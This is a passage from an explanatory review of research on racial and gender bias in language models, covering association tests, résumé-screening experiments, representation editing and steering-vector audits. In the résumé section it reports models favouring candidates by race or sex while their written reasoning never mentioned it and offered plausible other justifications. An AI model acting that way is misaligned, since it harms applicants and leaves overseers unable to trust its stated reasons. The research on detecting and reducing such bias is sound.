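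The tests also force the model to choose an answer, and Sun and colleagues always took the most likely one. A model that gave the stereotyped pairing a 51% probability on every prompt would therefore score 100%. The score measures how consistently a model leans one way, not how strongly.

Better instruction-following could also raise the score. A base model that picks whichever label comes first, regardless of the words, will score about 50% because the researchers varied the order. Post-training that makes its answers depend on the words would reveal associations it already had. This may also help explain why Bai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found stronger implicit bias in larger models.

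Some associations are accurate. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that emerged in neighbourhoods with many migrants. Language models associated its words with people from a migration background, as did 83 human participants. The association was stronger in larger and newer models. The models gave similar answers when asked directly, and Oldenhof and colleagues argue that, for language models, "implicit" and "explicit" mainly describe the method of testing. Bai and colleagues point out that a model without any such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

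An auditor can use word association to find groups and topics that need a closer look. To show that a model's dependence on race or sex affects people, the auditor also needs to test the model's decisions about people, using names or other realistic signals of race or sex. Bai and colleagues' decision test comes closer to this. Oldenhof and colleagues cite research in which models associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

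### Models that reason before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on models from 2024 and 2025, using 15 of the stereotypes. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
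|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison is the best evidence that reasoning can reduce the score, because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The GPT row compares two different models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning.

Reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt more than any other. It had almost no effect on associations with skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light", possibly because these words also have meanings unrelated to people. That fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the aligned model avoids the stereotype when race is unmistakable.

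Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive words, such as "restore", or near negative ones, such as "cause". Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't suppress word associations in general. It may instead give a model more opportunity to apply what it learned about stereotypes in post-training. The researchers did not test this explanation by analysing the written reasoning, and they caution that a lower score on this test may not mean less bias elsewhere.

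The benefit also varies between models. In medicine, Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in bias when they compared DeepSeek's reasoning model with its standard one. Asking a model to check its answer has mixed results. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT paired words with "Sara" and "John", then pointed out the bias in its pairings when the user asked whether it could be wrong. But GPT-4 missed most of the bias in its own responses when Bai and colleagues asked it to check them.

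### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

A chat model sometimes needs to recognise demographic information, for instance to translate a name correctly. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tests whether stereotypes about professions can be removed from Google's Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising the race and gender associated with names.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into more interpretable parts. A single number in a representation usually contributes to many concepts, so changing it has many effects. The autoencoder learns to rewrite the whole representation $h$ as a sum:

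$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present. Training keeps most of the thousands of features at zero for any one input, so each tends to respond to something specific, such as computer code or dates. To remove a feature, a researcher sets its $f_i$ to zero and lets the model continue. SHIFT, the method that removed gender from the biographies of nurses and professors, uses features of the same kind.

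Shan and Mueller gave the model lists of names or professions and asked it to label each item with a race, gender or level of education. They removed 100 features per layer, which they chose in two main ways. Attribution selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer, and correlation selects those most active when a particular group is present.

The bias measure is how far the labels for each profession are from a reference distribution. For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share, and for education it is the actual distribution among US workers.

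| Features removed | Change in bias | Accuracy on names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Race, by attribution | −34% | 94.9% and 92.9% |
| Race, by correlation | +24% | 94.9% and 95.2% |
| Gender, by attribution | −6% | 87.3% and 88.0% |
| Education, by attribution | +75% | not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −31% | not applicable |

The first row is the best evidence that a developer can reduce a stereotype without removing the model's ability to recognize the group. A model that answered at random would also look unbiased because it would spread its labels evenly, but it could not have identified race from names with 93% accuracy. The improvement was uneven, with bias falling for sheriffs and engineers but rising for janitors and carpenters. The small improvement for gender came almost entirely from cook, CEO and supervisor, three of the 41 professions.

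For education, removing features by attribution made the model fall back on its most common answer. Before the removal, it assigned teachers a bachelor's degree 75% of the time and a master's 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always chose a bachelor's. For counsellors, the share assigned a master's fell from 75% to zero. Professions really do require different levels of education, so the rise in "bias" is largely a loss of knowledge. The researchers conclude that developers need a different method for each attribute.

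The most influential race and gender features responded to dates, technical language and computer code, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller interpret these as proxies for competence. But the prompts require a rigid, code-like format, so some of these features may just help the model produce the list.

The results depended on the format. When the researchers asked for the label before the word instead of after it, removing features tended to increase racial bias and made the model worse at recognising race from names.

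The gender results were better in ordinary sentences than in the word lists. On 240 sentences in which a pronoun contradicts the stereotype for an occupation, removing the features selected by attribution raised the model's accuracy at identifying whom the pronoun referred to from 69.6% to 79.6%. Removing only the features selected by both attribution and correlation raised it to 78.3%, even though this had not reduced gender bias in the word lists. A developer who relied on the lists would have rejected a change that helped in sentences.

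## Language models that screen résumés

An employer that screens résumés with a chat model can try to prevent discrimination by adding an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder that it is illegal. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that large gaps between groups returned once the prompt described a real employer, although earlier tests had suggested that such instructions work. They then reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal representations.

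### Four instructions against bias

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés from information technology workers and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each of the other 111 the names and pronouns of Black and White men and women, and asked eight models whether to interview the candidate. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet) and four had open weights. Every prompt included one of these instructions:

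- a short reminder that it is illegal to discriminate by gender, race or pregnancy
- a stronger warning, from earlier research by Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either for or against historically disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and for job requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups
- a long statement on equal opportunity, which warns that a language model may favour one group with good intentions

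The simple test added almost nothing else. The realistic test added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some cases the job's location. The table gives averages across the four instructions when the models answered only yes or no. A positive gap means the model chose Black candidates more often than White candidates with the same résumés.

| Model | Interview rate, simple test and with Meta's details | Racial gap in points, simple test and with Meta's details |
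|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% and 40% | 1.9 and 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% and 54% | −0.7 and 10.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% and 68% | 1.1 and 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% and 49% | 0.5 and 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% and 59% | 1.1 and 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% and 83% | 0.5 and 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% and 80% | 0.5 and 2.1 |

With a single instruction, the gap reached 15 points. The models also favoured women over men, usually by a smaller margin. GPT-4o favoured women even in the simple test, by an average of 3.8 points.

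The racial gaps shrank when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, although GPT-4o's gap was still nearly 4 percentage points. They then added a rule to accept only candidates in about the top 10%, and the average gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. With one instruction, GPT-4o interviewed 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones, so Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview even though the gap was only about six points.

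### Did the instructions stop working?

The models accepted most candidates in the simple test, which may have hidden an existing preference. Suppose a Black-sounding name multiplies the odds of an interview by 1.35. A candidate with a 95% chance then rises to 96%, while a candidate with a 50% chance rises to 57%. Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rates fell the most, also developed the largest gaps.

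This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4 Sonnet's racial gap differed widely at similar interview rates. In the simple test with the first instruction, it selected about 79% of candidates for interviews, and the gap was 0.5 points. With Meta's details and the third instruction, it selected 82%, and the gap was 7.5 points.

The published results also lack a comparison prompt that has none of the four instructions, so we can't tell whether the instructions helped in the simple test or contributed to the preference for Black and female candidates in the realistic one.

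The preference for Black or female candidates persisted at about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity section of Meta's careers page, which they had suspected was the cause. It also appeared when they used a description of Palantir, a software company, and a job in Texas. The Palantir test is less informative because that description also includes a call for people from varied backgrounds. The cause remains unknown, but favouring candidates because of race or sex is disparate treatment whatever the cause.

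The direction of the effect differs from that in the decision test by Bai and colleagues, where models more often disadvantaged the marginalised group. That test asked models to divide stereotyped roles between two people, whereas a résumé screener judges one candidate at a time.

### Colleges as a proxy for race

Many employers try to prevent discrimination by removing names from résumés. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added one line saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard University or Morehouse College) or had mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

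With Meta's details in the prompt, all four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B and between 2 and 3 points for the other two.

A college can also suggest prestige or an academic specialty, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The better evidence is that editing the models' representation of race and gender, using examples unrelated to these colleges, removed most of the gap.

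### Reasoning that leaves out race and sex

An employer may not be able to detect a biased decision by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked for mentions of race or gender in the written justifications of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. They found none in any condition where the decisions showed significant bias.

They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason using reinforcement learning. It selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's name and pronouns changed its decision, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases either. Some of those 63 decisions may have changed by chance, but the overall gap was too large for chance to explain.

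One résumé described about 20 years of information technology work, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing the military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the two.

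Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model's reasoning is more likely to reflect how it reached its answer when the task is too hard to do without reasoning. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Most résumés contain both strengths and weaknesses, so the model can usually find reasons for either decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the comparison. Its system uses a language model to propose features that might affect a decision, rewrites applications with more or less of each feature, and checks whether decisions change. It counts a bias as unmentioned if the reasoning cites that feature in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

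They applied it to seven models that wrote out their reasoning, using the résumés from Karvonen and Marks. Five models favoured women and five favoured Black candidates, typically by 3 to 5 points, with no mention of this in their reasoning. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, although the job description did not mention languages. A further test suggested that this was partly a response to ethnicity or culture.

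The results also show that the models sometimes mention race and sex. The system discarded many other effects because the models' responses had mentioned them. One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and one Grok response inferred a candidate's race from the name "Shanice". Grok still showed racial preferences of about 3 points that its responses didn't mention.

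Other research finds only a loose link between reasoning and decisions. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* reports that the correlation between bias in the reasoning steps and bias in the output was mostly below 0.6 across five models. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés and found that the models' decisions often diverged from their stated reasons.

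### Moving representations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's own mitigation, affine concept editing, changes the model's representation of each token (a word or part of a word) while the model runs. For race, it works like this at each layer:

1. Run the model on computer-written decision scenarios about Black and White people. Average the representations for each group over all tokens, which gives $r_+$ and $r_-$.
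2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and scale the result to length 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero:

$$\tilde d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde d}{\lVert \tilde d \rVert}$$

3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along the direction $u$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

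4. When the model reads a résumé, move every token's representation $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The researchers compute a second direction for gender in the same way and apply both edits at every token and every layer.

Suppose the two group averages along $u$ are 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. The edit changes a token with value 2.8 by −0.8 and a token with value 1.3 by +0.7. Both end at 2, so later layers get no information about group from this direction.

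Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors, would instead set the value to 0, far from the values for both groups. In early trials, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers after this kind of deletion.

Unlike LEACE, the affine edit doesn't guarantee that linear probes will fail, even on the data used to compute it. Dividing by the standard deviations usually turns $u$ away from the line between the group averages. If the averages differ by $(1, 1)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, then $u$ points along $(1, 2)$. After the edit, the averages still differ by $(0.4, -0.2)$, which a linear probe could detect. Karvonen and Marks aimed to change decisions, not to remove every trace of race and gender. Their evidence concerns whether the models use this information, and they report no probe results to show whether the models still encode it.

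### What the edit changed

The next table shows results for the four open models with Meta's details in the prompt. A negative gap means the model favoured White candidates or the mostly White colleges. General ability is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Racial gap from names, before and after | Gap from colleges, before and after | General ability, before and after |
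|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 and −0.6 | 7.6 and −1.0 | 79.9% and 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 and 0.2 | 7.6 and −2.1 | 73.2% and 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 and 0.5 | 2.6 and 1.0 | 77.3% and 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 and −0.5 | 2.3 and 0.3 | 75.7% and 75.2% |

The edit also worked when the prompt combined General Motors' details with the top-10% rule. Across all these tests, the average gap after the edit was usually under 1 point. The largest remaining gap was in Mistral Small, which favored women by 2.4 points, down from 6.8.

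Larger gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with the third instruction and men by 3.2 points with the fourth, yet its average gender gap was 0.7 points. An employer would use one instruction, not the average of four. However, the gaps for single instructions are imprecise because the test used only 111 résumés.

Mitigation can equalize interview rates by raising one group's rate or lowering the other's. Mistral Small's interview rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while its rate for White candidates stayed at about 33%. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 59% to 67% for Black candidates and from 48% to 67% for White candidates.

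Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral Small but not Gemma-3 12B, where both groups ended with a higher rate than the favoured group had before the edit. The edit must have affected something besides the racial preference, and Gemma-3 12B also lost more general ability than the other models. The résumés don't record who deserved an interview, so the experiment can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

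### A race subspace that did not transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each application was a sentence or two with a name and a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters.

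The researchers measured bias by giving the same qualifications to Asian, Black, Latino and White applicants and recording each decision as 1 for yes or 0 for no. They calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions for each set of qualifications, then averaged the results and multiplied by 100 to get a score from 0 to 50. Gemma scored 13.5 on admissions, where it accepted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants.

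Instructing the models to avoid bias did not work. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score on admissions to 19.6 and more than doubled its score on hiring. Telling it that affirmative action should not affect the decision lowered both scores to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. Llama often accepted almost everyone instead.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for the part of the representation that carries race. They trained a subspace, a set of directions, so that copying its contents from one applicant to another had the same effect on the decision as changing the name. If $P$ extracts the part of a representation inside the subspace, $t$ is the applicant and $s$ is the applicant whose race they copy, the edited representation is

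$$h' = h(t) - P\,h(t) + P\,h(s)$$

For Gemma, the subspace that reduced bias best had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions. On a balanced test, editing this subspace produced the same decision as changing the applicant's name about 85% of the time. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 on admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 on hiring.

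They next applied a subspace trained on admissions to other prompts:

| New setting | Bias score, before and after | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 and 2.7 | 4.0 after deleting a random subspace |
| Qualifications in a list instead of a sentence | 9.5 and 3.1 | Acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4% |
| Race stated explicitly | 22.3 and 4.8 | 5.1 after averaging the whole representation |

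Nguyen and Tan count only the first row as a success, but a random subspace did nearly as well there. In the second row, the bias score fell because the model rejected almost everyone. Stating race explicitly also reversed the original bias, with Gemma then accepting only 19% of White applicants and at least 57% of every other group.

Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from one kind of text and tested them on another. Several differences could explain why their edit transferred better:

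- They used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, which may represent race more consistently than models with 2 or 3 billion.
- They computed one direction per attribute from group averages, without looking at any decisions. Nguyen and Tan trained hundreds of directions to reproduce decisions on one task, so their subspace could include details of that task and its format.
- They edited every token at every layer. Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last token, just before the answer, where information about race is mixed with the decision itself.

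The second and third differences seem the most likely causes, because they explain why changing a sentence to a list could turn nearly every decision into a rejection. But nobody can be sure without trying both methods on the same model. Karvonen and Marks also had an easier task, with two racial groups and similar yes-or-no prompts throughout. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which reuses some of their résumés, likewise changed hiring decisions with a single direction, in this case for expertise.

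### Asking a blinded copy

Employers that use a commercial model can't edit its representations. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested an alternative in which the model can consult a copy of itself that hasn't seen the person's race or sex.

They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and a blind version that mentioned neither. They compared the log odds of a "yes" in each of the eight versions with the log odds in the blind version. The table gives the average distance between the two.

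| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Blind version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about four. Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and the instruction to imagine not knowing moved them furthest.

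A model's answers can move further from the blind answer even as the gap between groups disappears. Suppose the blind answer is 1, and the model answers 1.5 for women and 0.5 for men. The average distance from the blind answer is 0.5, and the gap is 1. If an instruction moves both answers to 4, the gap falls to 0 but the average distance grows to 3.

In the experiment, the instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. Adding the blind version to the conversation left no significant difference by race or sex, but it moved the answers much further from the answers to the blind version than they were with no instruction, which a check of group averages would have missed.

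The shifts also differed between applicants. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men when given no instruction and women when told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's sex.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. They also didn't always redact the prompts fully. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or sex, but it left pronouns such as "she" in a third of its calls, and Qwen left them in 78%.

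For the main test, the researchers therefore wrote the redacted prompt themselves and showed each model its blind answer. Both models mostly adopted that answer. Their responses were closer to the blind answers than when they were given no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage.

This is good evidence that models will defer to a blind answer, but not that they can reliably obtain one without help. An employer that can redact a résumé correctly could send the model only the redacted version and skip the second step.

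Redaction also removes only the signals the editor recognises. These scenarios mentioned race and sex openly, while a real résumé contains proxies such as colleges. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open-weight models, which found that de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity through their prose.

### Tests on models released in 2026

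Newer models show smaller gaps in simple tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in having a typically Black or a typically White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. No later model significantly favoured them, and most favoured Black candidates. These are the results for the four models released in 2026:

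| Model | Advantage for Black candidates | Advantage for women |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 points | significant, size not stated |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 points | significant, size not stated |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.1 points (not significant) | −0.1 points (not significant) |

The gender test covered only 13 of the 14 models. Gao and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini as the two newer models without a significant gender gap. The entries for women in the first two rows therefore hold only if both models were among the 13.

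Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for bias against Black candidates and then moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, but GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5-397B still have larger gaps than several models from 2024. The evidence for the start of the pattern also comes from a single 2023 model.

The overall gap between groups can be small even when many individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) favoured Black candidates by 3 points overall, but it decided differently on the two candidates in 15% of pairs. Some of those differences may be due to particular names rather than race.

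Two other studies found even less bias. Roy and colleagues detected little or no bias from names that signalled race, ethnicity or Indian caste. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, who compared applications that differed only by name in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Having the model rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

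Gao and colleagues' results are closer to those from Karvonen and Marks's simple test than to those from the realistic one. Their prompts named the firm and the location but included no culture description, top-10% rule or anti-bias instruction, and they switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. In 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet also had racial gaps of only about 1 point until Karvonen and Marks added Meta's details.

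## White-box audits of models that pass behavioural tests

Many recent language models show little bias when an auditor changes only the name on an application. Either the models don't use race or gender, or the test was too weak to reveal that they do. In the résumé experiments, for instance, large racial gaps appeared only when the prompt described a real employer. In a white-box audit, the auditor looks for hidden dependence by intervening on the model's internal representation of race or gender. This requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors rarely get.

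The audits below examined chat models that had been through their developers' general post-training. The auditors did not apply any bias-specific mitigation. If such a model depends on race or gender, general post-training either left that dependence in place or created it.

### Causal mediation analysis

Steering audits developed from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces an effect. For example, a drug may fight a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. They treated the model's internal components as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in the drug example.

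After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. For each component, Vig and colleagues then measured two further effects:

- The indirect effect is the change when the sentence still contains "nurse" but the component takes the value it has for "man".
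- The direct effect is the change when the sentence contains "man" but the component keeps the value it has for "nurse".

In the small version of GPT-2, much of the gender effect ran through a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

Every value that Vig and colleagues inserted came from a real sentence. A steering audit instead moves the representation along a chosen direction, by an amount the auditor sets. This lets the auditor vary race or gender gradually, but the model may end up in a state that no real input produces.

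### Finding a direction for gender

The audit takes its steering vectors from a method by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. The method uses the model's own answers instead of human labels:

1. Ask the model which gender each of many sentences describes. The score of sentence $x$ is $s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$.
2. Treat sentences with scores above 0.05 as female, those below −0.05 as male, and the rest as neutral.
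3. Subtract the average neutral representation $\bar h_o$ from each representation $h_x$, and average the female sentences with their scores as weights:

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x - \bar h_o)}{\sum_x s_x}$$

4. Do the same for the male sentences, scale both averages to length 1 and subtract the male one from the female one.
5. Repeat this at every layer, and keep the layer whose direction best separates female from male in new sentences.

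In eight chat models, a sentence's position along the chosen direction correlated with its score at 0.85 to 0.98. Removing the direction lowered the typical size of the scores from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. A single direction therefore misses much of what determines the answer in some models.

### The audit, step by step

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built an audit on this method. To check whether a credit model depends on gender, an auditor works as follows:

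1. Write prompts that describe loan applicants, and set the gender in each to "unknown".
2. Extract a gender direction $\hat v$, of length 1, from separate text that need not mention loans.
3. For each applicant, measure how far the representation $h$ already lies along the direction, $\rho = (h - \bar h_o)\cdot \hat v$. Remove that amount and add a push of chosen strength $\lambda$:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda k\,\hat v$$

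4. Run the rest of the model and record the output. Repeat this for 11 values of $\lambda$ from −1 (male) to 1 (female).
5. Fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope $S$ is the sensitivity score, and the model passes if $|S| \le \varepsilon$, a threshold that the auditor chooses.

Removing $\rho$ puts every applicant at the same neutral point, much as affine concept editing did for résumés. The slope estimates the output's directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the representation moves along the vector.

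The number $k$ scales the push for each model. It is the distance between strongly female and strongly male sentences along the direction, divided by the difference between their scores. Suppose strongly female sentences lie at 6 with a score of 0.9, and strongly male ones lie at −4 with a score of −0.7. Then $k$ is 10/1.6 = 6.25. Full pushes towards female and male reach 6.25 and −6.25, which is slightly past the strongly female sentences but well past the strongly male ones.

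As an example of a slope, suppose a model gives these average probabilities of "bad credit":

| Push $\lambda$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bad credit" | 34% | 33% | 30% | 29% | 24% |

Because the values of $\lambda$ average zero, the slope is

$$S = \frac{\sum \lambda y}{\sum \lambda^2} = \frac{-34 - 16.5 + 0 + 14.5 + 24}{1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1} = \frac{-12}{2.5} = -4.8$$

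The model would fail at a threshold of 1 point, and the minus sign means that it treats women as better risks. The gap between the two ends is 10 points, about twice the slope, so a slope of 5 does not mean a five-point gap between groups.

A slope near zero doesn't rule out dependence. The line would also be flat if a model penalised both very masculine and very feminine applicants, or if gender helped some applicants and hurt others by the same amount.

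### Courts, credit, admissions and medicine

Cyberey and colleagues tried the audit on four simulated tasks and compared it with a black-box test on each:

- Courts: the model reads one statement by a defendant, in African-American English or Standard American English, and decides whether to convict. In a separate question, it chooses between a life sentence and death. The statement is the only evidence. The black-box test compares the dialects.
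- Credit: the model rates 1,000 applicants to a German bank as good or bad risks. The black-box test changes the stated gender.
- Admissions: the model decides on the invented university applicants that Nguyen and Tan used. The black-box test changes the first name.
- Medicine: the model answers multiple-choice exam questions about patients. The black-box test changes the patient's stated gender or ethnicity.

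The audit covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, along with models specialised in law, finance or medicine. On credit, Llama 3.1 rated women as bad risks only 0.7 points less often than men in the black-box test, but its white-box slope was −5.1 points. On convictions, the legal model Saul-7B showed a gap of 2.9 points between the dialects and a slope of 19.7 points towards convicting Black defendants.

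In admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found differences of less than 1 point. Cyberey and colleagues included these tasks to check that steering doesn't show bias in every task, and the results suggest that it doesn't.

In admissions, though, steering missed a dependence that a simple prompt revealed. When the prompt stated the applicant's race along with the name, Qwen2.5 favoured Black applicants by 3.2 points, but its steering slopes for race were only 0.9 and 0.1 with two steering vectors. Ministral favoured Black applicants by 2.0 points when the prompt stated race, but both of its steering slopes were in the opposite direction.

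### When the prompt states the defendant's race

The methods disagreed much more in the court task. Cyberey and colleagues repeated the black-box test with the defendant's race stated outright, and repeated the steering with a vector from another dataset, in which people had written one text from their own racial identity and one from the perspective of a different racial identity. The table gives the effect on convictions in points, where a positive number means more convictions of Black defendants.

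| Model | Black-box, dialect changed | Black-box, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Saul-7B's score fell by three-quarters with the identity vector. The researchers attribute the drop to the method choosing different layers and scaling for the two vectors. Whatever the reason, 20 points is not a reliable estimate of Saul-7B's racial bias.

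For the other three models, the vectors gave similar scores, which Cyberey and colleagues treat as evidence that steering is more robust than black-box testing. But the vectors in each pair point in similar directions (their cosine similarities are 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction), and that alone explains some of the agreement.

Black-box tests can also disagree with each other, because dialect and stated race are different inputs. All four models pass a behavioural test based on dialect, but when the prompt stated race, they convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points. They would therefore fail a test based on stated race, and this strong evidence that they use race came from an ordinary prompt. A plausible explanation is that an explicit mention of race triggers what the models learned about discrimination in post-training, as it did in the word-association tests.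 Steering towards "Black" may bypass that training, which would explain why it has the opposite effect.

The dialect vector may also encode more than race. The sentences used to build it differ in spelling, slang and formality, and a model might convict a defendant who sounds informal regardless of the race it infers. These differences cannot easily explain the whole effect, because the identity vector comes from a different kind of text and still raised convictions in every model. They could explain part of its size, especially since the test sentences came from the same datasets as the dialect vector.

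### Do real names have the same effect?

Cyberey and colleagues ran two checks on whether steering reflects how the models treat real inputs. In one, they left gender out of the credit profiles and added first names from US birth records, from names given only to boys to names given only to girls. The share of children with a given name who were girls correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the name's position along the model's gender direction. The table shows how much more often the models rated women than men as bad risks, in percentage points.

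| Model | Steering | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names for one sex only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −4.3 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2 | −1.3 or −1.8 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Finance model (Fin-Llama3) | −3.7 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.8 |

(The paper gives both figures for Qwen2.5 with gender stated.)

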